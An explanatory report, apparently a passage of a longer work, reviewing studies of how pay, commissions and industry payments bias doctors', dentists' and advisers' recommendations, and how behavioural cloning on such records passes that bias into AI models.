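In the Beijing experiments the doctor's stake in a sale was either present or absent. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, measured the response to a small change in fees across the United States. Medicare, which covers older Americans, calculates a doctor's fee roughly as follows:

fee = national rate × relative value of the service × local adjustment.

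The relative value reflects the work and equipment that a service requires, and the local adjustment reflects rents and wages. In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89. The local adjustment immediately rose in counties that joined more expensive neighbours and fell in those that joined cheaper ones, although their patients and costs had not changed. Fees mostly rose in rural areas and fell in cities, so Clemens and Gottlieb allowed for the possibility that rural and urban medicine were developing differently anyway.

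On average, a 2% rise in fees led to 3% more care, though doctors took several years to respond in full. The average service became more intensive, but doctors did not see many more patients or perform many more services. This is partly because raising all fees by the same percentage makes expensive services relatively more attractive. Suppose a doctor can choose between a service with a fee of 50 that costs her 40 to provide and one with a fee of 200 that costs her 180. Her markups are 10 and 20. If both fees rise by 2%, the markups become 11 and 24, and the difference between them grows from 10 to 13.

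The response was strongest for elective procedures, such as cataract surgery and colonoscopy, and very small for dialysis and cancer procedures. This suggests that pay influences advice most when the medical case is open to judgement, and least when the wrong choice would obviously harm the patient.

Clemens and Gottlieb estimated a causal effect of pay on the amount of care, but more care is not necessarily over-treatment. Some patients may have had cataract surgery that they needed and would otherwise have gone without. Among patients with heart disease, the researchers found no significant effect of the additional care on deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

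Lower fees can lead doctors to treat more. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025), a review of research on doctors' incentives, describes a French study by Coudin and colleagues in which price controls increased the number of procedures by more than 80%. The doctors seem to have made up for lost income by doing more procedures.

### Doctors who refer patients to their own machines

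A doctor *self-refers* when she sends a patient for a scan or treatment that earns her money even without a referral fee, often because her practice owns the equipment.

Intensity-modulated radiation therapy is an expensive form of radiotherapy that some urology practices had begun to provide themselves. In *Urologists' Use of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* (2013), Jean Mitchell used Medicare claims to compare these practices with similar ones that had no financial stake in the treatment. Practices that acquired the service went from treating 13.1% of their newly diagnosed patients with it to 32.3%. In the comparison practices, the share rose from 14.3% to 15.6%.

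The comparison practices show that a general trend towards radiotherapy cannot account for most of the rise. But the practices that chose to invest may already have expected to use radiotherapy more. Men with prostate cancer also have several reasonable options, including surgery and regular monitoring, so the figures do not show how many of the additional treatments were inappropriate.

Clemens and Gottlieb offer weaker evidence on imaging. Where Medicare fees rose, doctors who were not radiologists provided more MRI scans. Some of them had apparently bought scanners, though the researchers describe the evidence that fees influenced these purchases as modest. If fees did influence them, a higher fee first leads a practice to buy a scanner, and owning it then gives the practice a reason to recommend scans for years.

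### Payments from drug companies

Drug and device companies pay doctors for talks and consulting, and buy them meals. The 2010 Affordable Care Act requires American companies to report most of these payments to the government, which gives researchers a large public record.

Ellenbogen and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Payments to Cardiologists Are Associated With Higher Medicare Spending*, used this record to study 26,805 cardiologists. Four in five received industry payments in 2022, but half of all the cardiologists received $409 or less. An additional $10,000 in payments was associated with $14.10 more in Medicare fees per patient, about 6% of the $244 average. When the researchers excluded cardiologists who had received nothing and capped the largest payments, the figure rose to $77.40.

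This is an association, and the causation could run the other way if companies seek out doctors who already use the newest treatments. The study also counts what the cardiologists billed for their own work, while a drug company mainly wants them to prescribe its drug. It is therefore a much weaker measure of how payments distort advice than studies that follow a particular drug.

Currie, MacLeod and Musen summarise several such studies. Carey and colleagues found that even a small payment raised a doctor's prescribing of the company's drug by about 2% over the next six months, and that larger payments made little difference. The doctors did not switch to less effective drugs or delay the move to cheap generic versions. But Newham and Valente found that payments led doctors to prescribe brand-name diabetes drugs in place of generics, and a second study by Carey's group linked payments to higher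 spending on cancer drugs with no improvement in survival. In other cases, companies mainly spread useful information. Shapiro found that two trials showing an antipsychotic drug had milder side effects than its rivals had little influence on prescribing until sales representatives visited doctors.

Payments also influence doctors who never receive them. Leila Agha and Dan Zeltzer (2022) used Medicare claims to identify unpaid doctors who shared patients with a paid colleague, and found that they too began to prescribe more of the paying company's drug. These unpaid doctors accounted for a quarter of the total increase in prescriptions. The effect was larger when the two doctors shared more patients.

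An unpaid doctor who copies a paid colleague she respects, or continues a prescription he started, has no conflict of interest to declare. Anyone who removed all paid doctors from a set of medical records would keep her prescriptions, and with them part of the influence they were trying to remove.

### Fixed payments and missing treatment

Field studies mostly find that providers give less care under capitation. Currie, MacLeod and Musen cite one by Ding and Liu (2021) in which providers paid this way used 12.2% fewer resources than others. They cut back most on physical therapy and diagnostic tests. Much of the omitted care may have been unnecessary, since patients did equally well.

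Part of the measured reduction may come from incomplete records, according to the review. A provider who earns nothing extra for a test has little reason to enter it in the claims data.

Capitation can also distort diagnoses. In South Carolina, Chorniy and colleagues followed children whose providers moved from fees for each service to fixed payments per patient, which were higher for patients with certain chronic conditions. Diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder rose by 11.6% and diagnoses of asthma by 8.2%, with no change in emergency visits or hospital stays. The providers may have found cases they had missed, or they may have diagnosed healthy children. In either case, the payment change affected the diagnoses in patients' records as well as their treatment.

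Showing under-treatment clearly requires knowing how much care each patient needed, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory. The Incidental Economist's *Physicians care about patients and money* describes an experiment by Heike Hennig-Schmidt, Reinhard Selten and Daniel Wiesen, who asked medical students to choose how many services to give hypothetical patients. HealthWorks Collective reports that students paid a fixed amount per patient (capitation) gave fewer services on average than were best for the patients. Students paid a fee for each service gave too many, especially to patients in good or intermediate health. The students also responded to how much patients would benefit, but not enough to cancel the influence of pay.

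### Computer repairs and financial advice

In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016), Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The shops charged about 70 euros on average when the customer did not mention insurance, and over 80% more when the customer said that insurance would cover the repair. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and hours that the shops billed but had not worked, so it combines over-treatment with overcharging.

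All the shops earned more by doing more work, whoever paid. As with Lu's 43%, the experiment shows how insurance increases an existing temptation, but not what the same repairers would have done on a salary.

In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar audited American financial advisers by sending them people trained to pose as clients with different existing portfolios. Advisers encouraged clients who were chasing recent high returns, a habit that generates business for advisers. They also steered clients towards actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. This advice fits the advisers' financial interests, but the researchers did not vary how advisers were paid, so it could also reflect a sincere belief in active funds.

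*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017), which reports audits of Indian life insurance agents, comes closer to showing an effect of pay. When the government required agents to disclose their commission on one product, they began to recommend other products that also paid high commissions but did not require disclosure. Agents who had recommended the first product because they thought it best for the client would have had little reason to drop it.

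### The estimates side by side

| Study | Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottschalk and colleagues | None; one patient, 180 dentists | 28% recommended an unneeded filling | Level |
| Si and colleagues | None; 492 visits | Something unnecessary in 72% | Level |
| Currie, Lin and Meng | Patient buys at the hospital or elsewhere | Antibiotics in 63% or 12% of visits | Effect of pay |
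| Lu, insured patients | Same | Unneeded drug in 64% or 28% | Effect of pay |
| Lu, uninsured patients | Same | 40% in both cases | Effect of pay |
| Kaiser and Schmid | Doctors may or may not sell drugs | Drug costs around 30% higher | Effect of pay on spending, not randomised |
| Clemens and Gottlieb | Fees 2% higher | 3% more care | Effect of pay on volume |
| Mitchell | Practice gains a stake in radiotherapy | Use up by 19 points, against 1 point elsewhere | Effect of pay on use, not randomised |
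| Carey and colleagues | Doctor receives a company payment | About 2% more prescribing of its drug | Effect of pay on prescribing |
| Agha and Zeltzer | Unpaid doctors who share patients with paid ones | A quarter of the total increase | Spread to unpaid colleagues |
| Ellenbogen and colleagues | $10,000 more in company payments | $14.10 more in fees per patient | Association |
| Ding and Liu | Capitation or other payment | 12.2% fewer resources | Effect of pay on volume |
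| Kerschbamer and colleagues | Customer insured or not | Bill more than 80% higher | Effect of insurance |

An average of these results would have no clear meaning. Some are shares of visits and others are percentages of spending, and only the studies with a scripted case establish what the right advice was. The changes in pay also differ greatly. Currie, Lin and Meng removed nearly all the profit from a sale, while Clemens and Gottlieb studied fee changes of a few per cent. Scaling up the second result to match the first would imply that abolishing fees reduces care by 150%, which is impossible. Effects can vary widely even within one experiment, as they did between insured and uninsured patients in Lu's, and the French price controls moved treatment in the opposite direction from the American fee changes. Researchers who use actors also pick cases in which the right answer is clear and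 the temptation strong, so their results may not apply to ordinary consultations. The most useful estimate for any set of records is one from a similar service with similar payment and insurance arrangements, but nobody has made such an estimate for many kinds of advice.

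## Self-interest, sincere belief or habit: why experts give the biased advice

A dentist who recommends an unneeded filling may know that the tooth can wait, or she may think she is helping the patient. The patient pays the same either way, but the dentist's motive matters more to someone training a model on her records, because it affects whether her advice would change if her fee did and whether she believes the reasons in her notes.

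An expert acts from *self-interest* when she gives advice she knows is worse because it pays her more. She acts from *sincere belief* when she is convinced that the profitable advice is right. She acts from *habit or pressure* when she follows local custom, fears a lawsuit or gives clients what they ask for. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Motive | If the fee changes | If the expert is the client | If she explains her advice |
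|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Her advice soon changes | She chooses something else for herself | She gives reasons she doesn't believe |
| Sincere belief | Her advice stays the same, at least for a while | She chooses what she recommends | She gives honest reasons that fit her other decisions |
| Custom | Her advice stays the same until her colleagues' does | She probably chooses what she recommends | She appeals to normal practice |
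| Fear of lawsuits or client demand | Her advice stays the same | She may choose less treatment | She appeals to caution or to the client's wishes |

No single test is enough to show why an expert gives biased advice. For example, a dentist who drills a patient's lesion might leave the same lesion alone in her own mouth, whether she drills for the money or because she fears lawsuits.

### Why decisions alone don't reveal the motive

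Currie, MacLeod and Musen set out a model in which pay, belief and diagnostic skill all influence a doctor's choice. She sees a noisy signal, such as an x-ray, which averages +1 for patients who need the intensive treatment and −1 for those who don't. She treats intensively whenever the signal is above a threshold:

threshold = [ln(*L* / *H*) + ln(*p*<sub>L</sub> / *p*<sub>H</sub>)] / (2 × skill²).

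Here *H* is what she gains by choosing the intensive treatment for a patient who needs it, and *L* is what she gains by choosing the modest one for a patient who doesn't. Both include her income as well as the patient's health. She believes a share *p*<sub>H</sub> of her patients need the intensive treatment and a share *p*<sub>L</sub> do not.

Suppose the right treatment is worth 10 more than the wrong one for either kind of patient, the doctor cares only about that, and she correctly believes that half her patients need the intensive treatment. If her skill is 1, her threshold is 0, and she over-treats 16% of the patients who don't need it. Now compare three colleagues who each differ from her in one respect:

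- One earns an extra 5 from the intensive treatment, so *H* is 15 and *L* is 5.
- One earns nothing extra but believes that three quarters of patients need it.
- One fears being sued if she misses a serious case, which adds 20 to *H*.

In each case the threshold falls to about −0.55 and the rate of over-treatment doubles to 33%. The three doctors would treat every patient identically, so a researcher could not tell them apart from any number of records of their decisions alone. If the fee disappeared, the doctor who had been motivated by it would return to 16% and the other two would stay at 33%.

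All three over-treat less when they diagnose better. With a skill of 2, they give the intensive treatment to only about 4% of the patients who don't need it. But if the extra income is more than 10, *L* becomes negative, and the doctor gives everybody the intensive treatment whatever the x-ray shows.

### Experts who choose for themselves

An estate agent who sells her own house keeps nearly the whole price, but on a client's house she earns only a commission, say 1.5%. Holding out for 3.7% more on a client's $300,000 house would raise the price by $11,100 but her commission by only about $167, which may not be worth another week and a half of viewings. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) found that agents' own homes did sell for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for observable differences. An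 agent who sincerely thought a quick sale was best would have sold her own house quickly too. Agents may also work harder to sell their own homes, or have homes that are better in ways the data do not capture, which could explain some of the gap.

*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) combined this kind of test with a difference in how doctors are paid. Doctors paid per service usually earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal birth, and the operation takes less time on average. In Californian hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), most doctors are salaried and the organisation bears the cost of the operation, so the incentive favours vaginal birth. The study compared 3,286 first-time mothers who were doctors with about 579,000 others from families with at least one college degree.

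| Caesarean rate | Other hospitals | HMO-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who were doctors | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Other mothers | 29.1% | 26.1% |

After adjustment for age, health and other differences, the caesarean rate for mothers who were not doctors was almost 5 percentage points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, while the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same in both. Outside the HMO's hospitals, doctors had a rate about 2 points lower than other mothers. All of that gap came from caesareans done after labour had started, when guidelines are often vague and the mother has no time for a second opinion.

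Relevant knowledge seems to matter more than status. In Texas, mothers who were doctors in specialties involving surgery, anaesthesia or the care of mothers and babies had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points lower than mothers who were not doctors. For mothers who were doctors in other fields, the rate was only about 1 point lower.

Fear of lawsuits could explain part of the pattern if obstetricians expect colleagues not to sue. Johnson and Rehavi reply that obstetricians would then have to expect doctors in some specialties to be less likely to sue than those in others. The gap was also at least as large in Texas, where malpractice law favours doctors more. They could not entirely rule out that obstetricians take more trouble over colleagues as a professional courtesy. To explain the pattern, though, courtesy would have to lead to doctors having more caesareans than other mothers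 in one kind of hospital and fewer in the other.

Even so, the study doesn't prove that obstetricians knew they were over-treating. Its data show how babies were delivered, not what obstetricians recommended, so an obstetrician may have sincerely advised surgery to a patient who knew enough to refuse. The money involved is also small. At Medicare rates, a caesarean pays about $370 more than a vaginal birth, so 2 extra operations per 100 births add about $7 to the average fee. A slight bias toward surgery in doubtful cases would be enough to produce the result, and an obstetrician might not notice it in herself.

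Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, studied doctors as patients in the American military health system, across many kinds of care. These doctors were not much better than other patients at avoiding care of little value, according to the Lown Institute's *Doctors as patients aren’t much better at avoiding overuse, study finds*. If doctors privately thought such care useless, they would probably refuse it for themselves. But a patient who is a doctor still relies on another doctor's advice, and the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, suggest that even well-informed patients mostly defer to whoever is treating them.

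The two studies are easier to reconcile if doctors' medical knowledge protects them as patients only within their own specialty. A geriatrician in labour is not much better protected than a lawyer, and most doctors who fall ill need care outside their specialty.

Doctors know that over-treatment exists. In a 2017 survey cited by the Lown Institute, they estimated on average that 20.5% of care in their own specialty was unnecessary. A doctor can give that answer and still believe that her colleagues are responsible for the unnecessary care.

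### Advisers who take their own advice

The best evidence for sincere belief comes from finance. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records from two Canadian firms whose advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold. The records cover nearly 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers from 1999 to 2013.

| | Clients | Advisers |
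|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge on the funds they bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share held in passive funds, such as index funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Previous year's rank of the funds they bought | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |

Buying expensive funds, trading frequently and picking last year's winners all tend to reduce returns, and the advisers did slightly more of each than their clients. After costs, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable market benchmarks. An adviser who knew that index funds were better and sold other funds for the commission would presumably have kept index funds in her own account.

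Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisers hold expensive funds as a sales tactic, so that they can tell clients they own them too. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser showed it to them. Advisers with large portfolios, for whom the tactic would cost most, invested even more like their clients. Advisers who left the industry kept buying the same kinds of funds. Clients who reported more financial knowledge also paid higher charges than those who reported little, which is odd if advisers were picking out naive clients to exploit.

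Commissions do not seem to have given the advisers these beliefs, because their trading did not change systematically from before they joined the industry to after they left. But pay can affect who works in a profession without changing anyone's mind. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm could respond to commissions by hiring people who sincerely favour expensive funds. The two firms in their study did not screen advisers in this way, but an adviser had to attract enough clients to stay in business. One who recommended cheap index funds would earn little commission from each client and might have to find other work.

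This makes inherited bias harder to measure. If commissions ended, these advisers would probably recommend much the same funds, so a model trained on their advice would count as having little inherited bias. But the model would still give expensive advice, and commissions might still explain why its training data came from these advisers rather than others.

### Custom, and what the Chinese hospitals can show

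Doctors also differ in ways that have no obvious connection with pay. Currie, MacLeod and Musen describe a study by Berndt and colleagues in which about two thirds of a typical doctor's antipsychotic prescriptions were for a single drug, and the favoured drug varied between doctors. David Cutler and colleagues distinguished "cowboys", who recommend aggressive treatment beyond what guidelines support, from "comforters", who prefer palliative care for the severely ill. For elderly heart attack patients, annual spending was 13% higher in areas where the share of cowboys was one standard deviation higher, but survival was no different. Fees may encourage cowboys, but doctors under the same fee schedule can be of either type.

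Si and colleagues found similar rates of over-treatment in private and public hospitals. If self-interest were the main cause, one might expect more in private hospitals, which have to support themselves. But the finding is weak evidence against self-interest, because both kinds of hospital paid their doctors in much the same way.

Other details of their study fit self-interest better. Doctors ordered unnecessary tests in 55% of visits and prescribed unnecessary drugs in 28%. China had already banned hospitals from profiting on many drugs, and Si and colleagues think the ban probably pushed doctors towards tests. A doctor who sincerely believed in the drugs would have had no reason to switch. Si and colleagues also cite a training programme in India that improved the quality of care but did not reduce unnecessary treatment, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause there.

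The clearest evidence of self-interest remains the Beijing antibiotic experiment, in which prescriptions fell sharply when the patient planned to buy the drugs elsewhere.

### An experiment that splits the causes

Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, tried to measure the share of over-treatment that money causes. They gave 120 Chinese medical students 20 questions from a licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was correct. Students could choose one drug or two, and the researchers counted every choice of two as over-treatment.

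Each student worked under one of three pay schemes:

- *Flat* pay was 3 yuan per question, whatever the student chose.
- *Progressive* pay was 2 yuan for one drug and 4 yuan for two, right or wrong.
- *Regressive* pay was 6 yuan for the correct drug alone, 4.5 for the correct drug plus a wrong one, 1.5 for one wrong drug, and nothing for two.

The researchers used a charity for sick children as a stand-in for the patient, giving it 8, 6, 2 or 0 yuan for the same four outcomes. After answering, the students saw a recommendation and an explanation from ChatGPT and could change their answer. ChatGPT had been right about 74% of the time in the researchers' own checks.

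| Pay | Chose two drugs: before AI | After AI | Included the correct drug: before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 24.3% | 16.0% | 56.3% | 77.3% |
| Progressive | 58.1% | 42.9% | 67.3% | 82.5% |
| Regressive | 26.0% | 9.8% | 66.1% | 77.5% |

Without AI, students chose two drugs about 25% of the time even when they gained nothing by it or lost money. Wang and colleagues attribute these choices to reasons other than money. Under progressive pay, which included a bonus for the second drug, students chose two drugs 58.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate that non-monetary reasons account for 43% of that rate and money for the other 57%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it applies only to progressive pay at these rates. Money would probably have accounted for less if the bonus had been smaller.

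The 43% is also a poor measure of belief or habit, because some of the prescribing counted as over-treatment was sensible hedging by students who did not know the answer. A second drug costs the patient 2 yuan if it is wrong and earns him 4 if it is right, so prescribing both drugs helps him whenever the student gives her second choice more than a one in three chance of being correct. Before the AI advice, patients earned about as much per question under progressive pay (4.87 yuan) as under flat pay (4.89 yuan), because the extra drugs were sometimes the right ones.

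The students did not have to worry about lawsuits or keep regular patients happy, and they had not spent years working for fees. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the pressures that might lead experts to sincerely believe in a profitable habit.

AI advice reduced over-treatment by 34% under flat pay, 26% under progressive pay and 62% under regressive pay. The average rate for the flat and regressive groups fell by half, from about 25% to 13%, while the additional over-treatment under progressive pay fell only from about 33 to 30 percentage points. By the same rough method, money's share rose from 57% to 70%. The threshold model would predict this if the AI mainly made students surer of the diagnosis, since a student who knows the right drug still earns 2 yuan more by adding a wrong one. However, no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come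 from taking a second look.

### What each motive leaves in the training data

A self-interested expert gives different advice in similar cases when the patient is insured, when the sale would go to someone else, or when the fee schedule changes. A developer can look for this pattern, but needs records of how the expert earned her money and who paid the bill. If every record comes from practices with the same fees, a doctor who knowingly over-treats looks just like one who believes in treating early.

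Written explanations can mislead whether or not the expert is sincere. Johnson and Rehavi did not adjust for some diagnoses, including labour that fails to progress, because these are subjective and a doctor may record one to justify a caesarean. A model trained on such notes would learn to recommend the unnecessary operation and give a medical reason for it. If the expert is sincere, even a careful reader would find no bad faith in her notes. She describes what she sees, her reasons fit her decisions, and colleagues with the same training agree with her. People recognise expertise by these same signs, so a developer who selects the most consistent and best-argued records may keep her errors and discard those of less articulate colleagues.

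If an expert sincerely believes her biased advice, its errors show up only when it is compared with an outside standard, such as a treatment guideline or a market benchmark. Experts' choices for themselves are not always a good enough standard. Training on those choices might have helped with caesareans, but a developer who trained a model on the Canadian advisers' own portfolios, hoping to avoid the influence of commissions, would have taught it to buy slightly more expensive funds than the advisers' clients did.

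## Copying decisions: how the distortion passes from records to a cloned model

A developer who trains a model by behavioural cloning usually collects records that experts or their employers made for other reasons, often to get paid. Pay can distort these records twice, first by changing what the expert does and then by changing what the expert writes down.

### Where the records come from

| Data | What they contain | How the expert's pay can affect them |
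|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Billed services, each with a diagnosis code | Advice that earns no fee may leave no claim |
| Medical records | Notes, test results, diagnoses and orders | Doctors may word a note to justify a bill |
| Prescriptions | Drug, dose and date, often without the reason | Doctors may sell the drug or take money from its maker |
| Written advice | Answers and articles by doctors, brokers or repairers | Authors may recommend what they sell |
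| Guidelines | Rules for typical cases | Authors may have ties to companies whose products they assess |

Guidelines can cause particular trouble because developers also use them to check other data. If experts who took money from a maker of filling material wrote a dental guideline that set the threshold for drilling too low, a model trained on it would over-treat. Comparing the model with the guideline would not reveal the error.

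Even undistorted records measure something other than illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data are unusual in measuring both a model's inputs and its outcomes imperfectly. Algorithms can therefore reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. "Moral hazard" is the economists' term for using more of a service because somebody else pays.

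A stroke, for example, appears in a hospital's records only if the patient notices the symptoms and seeks care, and a doctor then recognises the stroke and enters the diagnosis. A well-insured person who sees doctors often is more likely to have a stroke recorded than someone who stays at home and hopes the numbness will pass. A model that predicts recorded strokes is therefore partly predicting who goes to the doctor. Its inputs have the same weakness, since a patient with no recorded heart disease may simply never have had their heart examined.

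Mullainathan (2021) describes a large-scale case of this in health programmes that use algorithms to choose which patients with several chronic conditions get extra help. These algorithms already cover more than a hundred million people. One accurately predicted how much care people would use, but not how much they needed. Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score.

### When the diagnosis follows the bill

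The dentist in the first example correctly recorded the lesion as shallow, so a developer could check her decision against a guideline and see that the filling was unnecessary. If she had recorded the lesion as deep, the filling would have looked justified.

Morreim (2025) argues in *Errors in the EMR*, a legal article on electronic medical records, that deliberate errors in these records depend largely on how doctors are paid. A doctor who earns a fee for each service may describe worse symptoms than the patient has, so that the insurer approves the treatment, or may record more work than she did. Under capitation, which pays a fixed sum per patient, doctors have an incentive to add diagnoses that raise that sum. Morreim discusses lawsuits against private Medicare plans over such additions.

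Suppose a group of dentists sees 100 shallow lesions and fills 35 of them, but records 20 of those 35 as deep. The records now contain 80 shallow lesions, 15 of them filled, and 20 "deep" ones, all filled. A developer who checks the treatments against the recorded diagnoses finds over-treatment in 19% of shallow lesions, when the true rate is 35%.

A model trained on these records to read x-rays and then recommend treatment would learn the false diagnoses. It would call some shallow lesions deep and recommend the treatment that a deep lesion requires. Each recommendation would follow the guideline for the stated diagnosis, so an auditor would have to check the x-rays to find the mistake.

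False entries also spread through copying. Morreim cites a study of 23,603 hospital notes. In a typical note, doctors had typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% from elsewhere and imported the remaining 36%. One exaggerated diagnosis can therefore appear in a dozen later notes, and a model may treat the copies as separate observations.

### A model that predicts the next medical event

Developers already train models on such records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models that the medical software company Epic built with researchers from Microsoft and Yale. The training data came from the records of 118 million patients and included 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, drug orders, test results and procedures. The developers put each patient's events in order and trained the models to predict the next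 one.

To make a forecast, Comet reads a patient's history and generates many possible continuations. If 31 of 100 continuations include a certain operation, the estimated chance of that operation is 31%. Training rewards correctly predicting an unnecessary scan as much as correctly predicting a necessary one. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that the records contain errors in documentation and clinical practice. They do not list how the doctor is paid among the kinds of data Comet receives.

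A forecast that a patient will have an operation is not advice to operate, but a busy doctor may well read it as a recommendation, and Waxler and colleagues want Comet to support clinical decisions. Forecasts and advice can be hard to separate even for a diagnosis. Comet often flagged a disease weeks before a doctor diagnosed it, but the researchers did not establish whether Comet had detected signs of the disease or signs that doctors were already looking for it.

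*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) combines such models with federated training, in which several institutions train one model without pooling their records. This helps protect patients' privacy but makes it harder for any one developer to search the records for the effects of pay.

### Why a clone learns the average decision

Cloning minimises an average penalty. For each record, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's actual decision.

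Consider a set of lesions that look identical in the data. If dentists filled a share *p* of them and the model recommends a filling with probability *q*, its average penalty is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A well-trained clone therefore recommends fillings as often as the dentists placed them, whatever their reasons were.

If a share *w* of the records comes from dentists who earn fees, who fill a share *f* of these lesions, and the rest come from salaried dentists, who fill a share *s*, the clone learns

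*q* = *w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *s*.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. When an expert's decision depends on something the learner cannot see, the learner copies her average decision over all the situations that look the same to it. The payment regime is one such influence if the records leave it out.

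Here is a full example, again with invented numbers. In minor cases, salaried experts over-treat 15% of clients and fee-paid experts over-treat 35%. Fee-paid experts supplied 80% of the records. The clone then over-treats

0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 15% = 31%.

If the fee-paid experts would have over-treated 15% on a salary, as the salaried experts did, the inherited bias is 31 − 15 = 16 percentage points. This assumption may be wrong if the two groups trained differently or chose their jobs for different reasons.

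The weight *w* is a share of records, which can differ greatly from the share of experts. If half the experts are fee-paid and each produces four times as many records as a salaried colleague, the fee-paid half supplies 80% of the data. Fees can easily have this effect, since they reward frequent visits.

Missing records can raise the rate further. In the same example, experts might file a claim for every intensive treatment but for only half of the visits that end in advice to wait. For every 100 minor cases, the claims would include 31 treatments and about 35 decisions to wait. A model trained on them would over-treat 47% of clients, even though the experts' advice had not changed.

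### What happens when the model has to choose

A clone may have learned a 31% probability of giving the intensive recommendation to a client with a minor problem. If it draws each answer at random using that probability, about 31% of these clients would get the intensive recommendation. If it always chooses the most likely answer, it would recommend the modest treatment every time, because 31% is less than half, and the over-treatment would disappear.

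Developers can set the model anywhere between these two by adjusting its *temperature*, a number that controls how strongly it favours likely answers. With two options and a temperature *T*, the probability *p* becomes

*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>).

A temperature of 1 leaves both probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1.

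| Over-treatment in the records | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (salaried experts only) | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| 31% (the mixture above) | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| 72% | 72% | 87% | 100% |

A low sampling temperature reduces over-treatment in cases where the demonstrators chose it less often than the right decision, and increases it in cases where they chose it more often. The same model could therefore be more careful than they were in some cases and more aggressive in others.

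A temperature of 0.5 reduces over-treatment from 31% to 17% but removes little of the inherited bias. A model trained only on salaried experts would fall from 15% to 3%, so the difference between the two models shrinks only from 16 points to 14. Pay therefore accounts for 14 of the remaining 17 points of over-treatment.

Some tools use a cut-off instead. Waxler and colleagues, for instance, counted patients as flagged for a disease if Comet estimated their risk at 10% or more. A treatment tool with that cut-off would recommend the intensive option to every client in the example, even if all its training records came from salaried experts.

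### Independent errors and shared incentives

Copying experts and then choosing the likeliest answer can produce a model that is better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a set level. They gave the models neither the ratings nor the rules. At a temperature close to zero, where a model almost always picks the likeliest move, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

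Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone of equally represented experts cannot beat the best of them if it samples at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. A low temperature works like a majority vote. If most weak chess players find the right move and the others blunder in different ways, the clone picks the right move. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where lowering the temperature helped a great deal.

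The vote did not always help. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players' moves were too similar. They measured less variety in the moves in that data set than in the other two, which supports this explanation.

A cloned model can average out some of the dentists' errors, such as those caused by tiredness or a blurred x-ray. If most dentists read a certain kind of lesion correctly, the clone may diagnose it better than any single dentist. But a fee they all receive pushes their decisions in the same direction, so its influence doesn't cancel out. Suppose dentists would fill 40% of a certain kind of borderline lesion without the fee and 60% with it. A clone that always chooses the likeliest answer would go from never filling such lesions to always filling them. The fee would raise the dentists' filling rate by 20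 percentage points and the clone's by 100. Collecting records from more dentists with the same fee would only give a more precise estimate of the 60% rate.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about inconsistent decisions, but for a different kind of learner, an algorithm that learns from the results of job interviews. In Cowgill's model, a recruiter chooses which candidates to interview. He favours one type, but random influences such as his mood sometimes outweigh that preference.

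Suppose the recruiter's bonus makes the stronger candidate worth 2 points more to him, but his prejudice makes the weaker one worth 3 points more. He picks the stronger candidate only if random influences add more than 1 point in her favour. If these influences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, he picks her 16% of the time, and the algorithm gets plenty of evidence that such candidates do well. If the standard deviation is 0.25, he picks her about 3 times in 100,000, and the algorithm gets almost no such evidence. Cowgill concludes that training can remove a human bias only if the decisions are noisy enough, and that complete removal requires extreme conditions.

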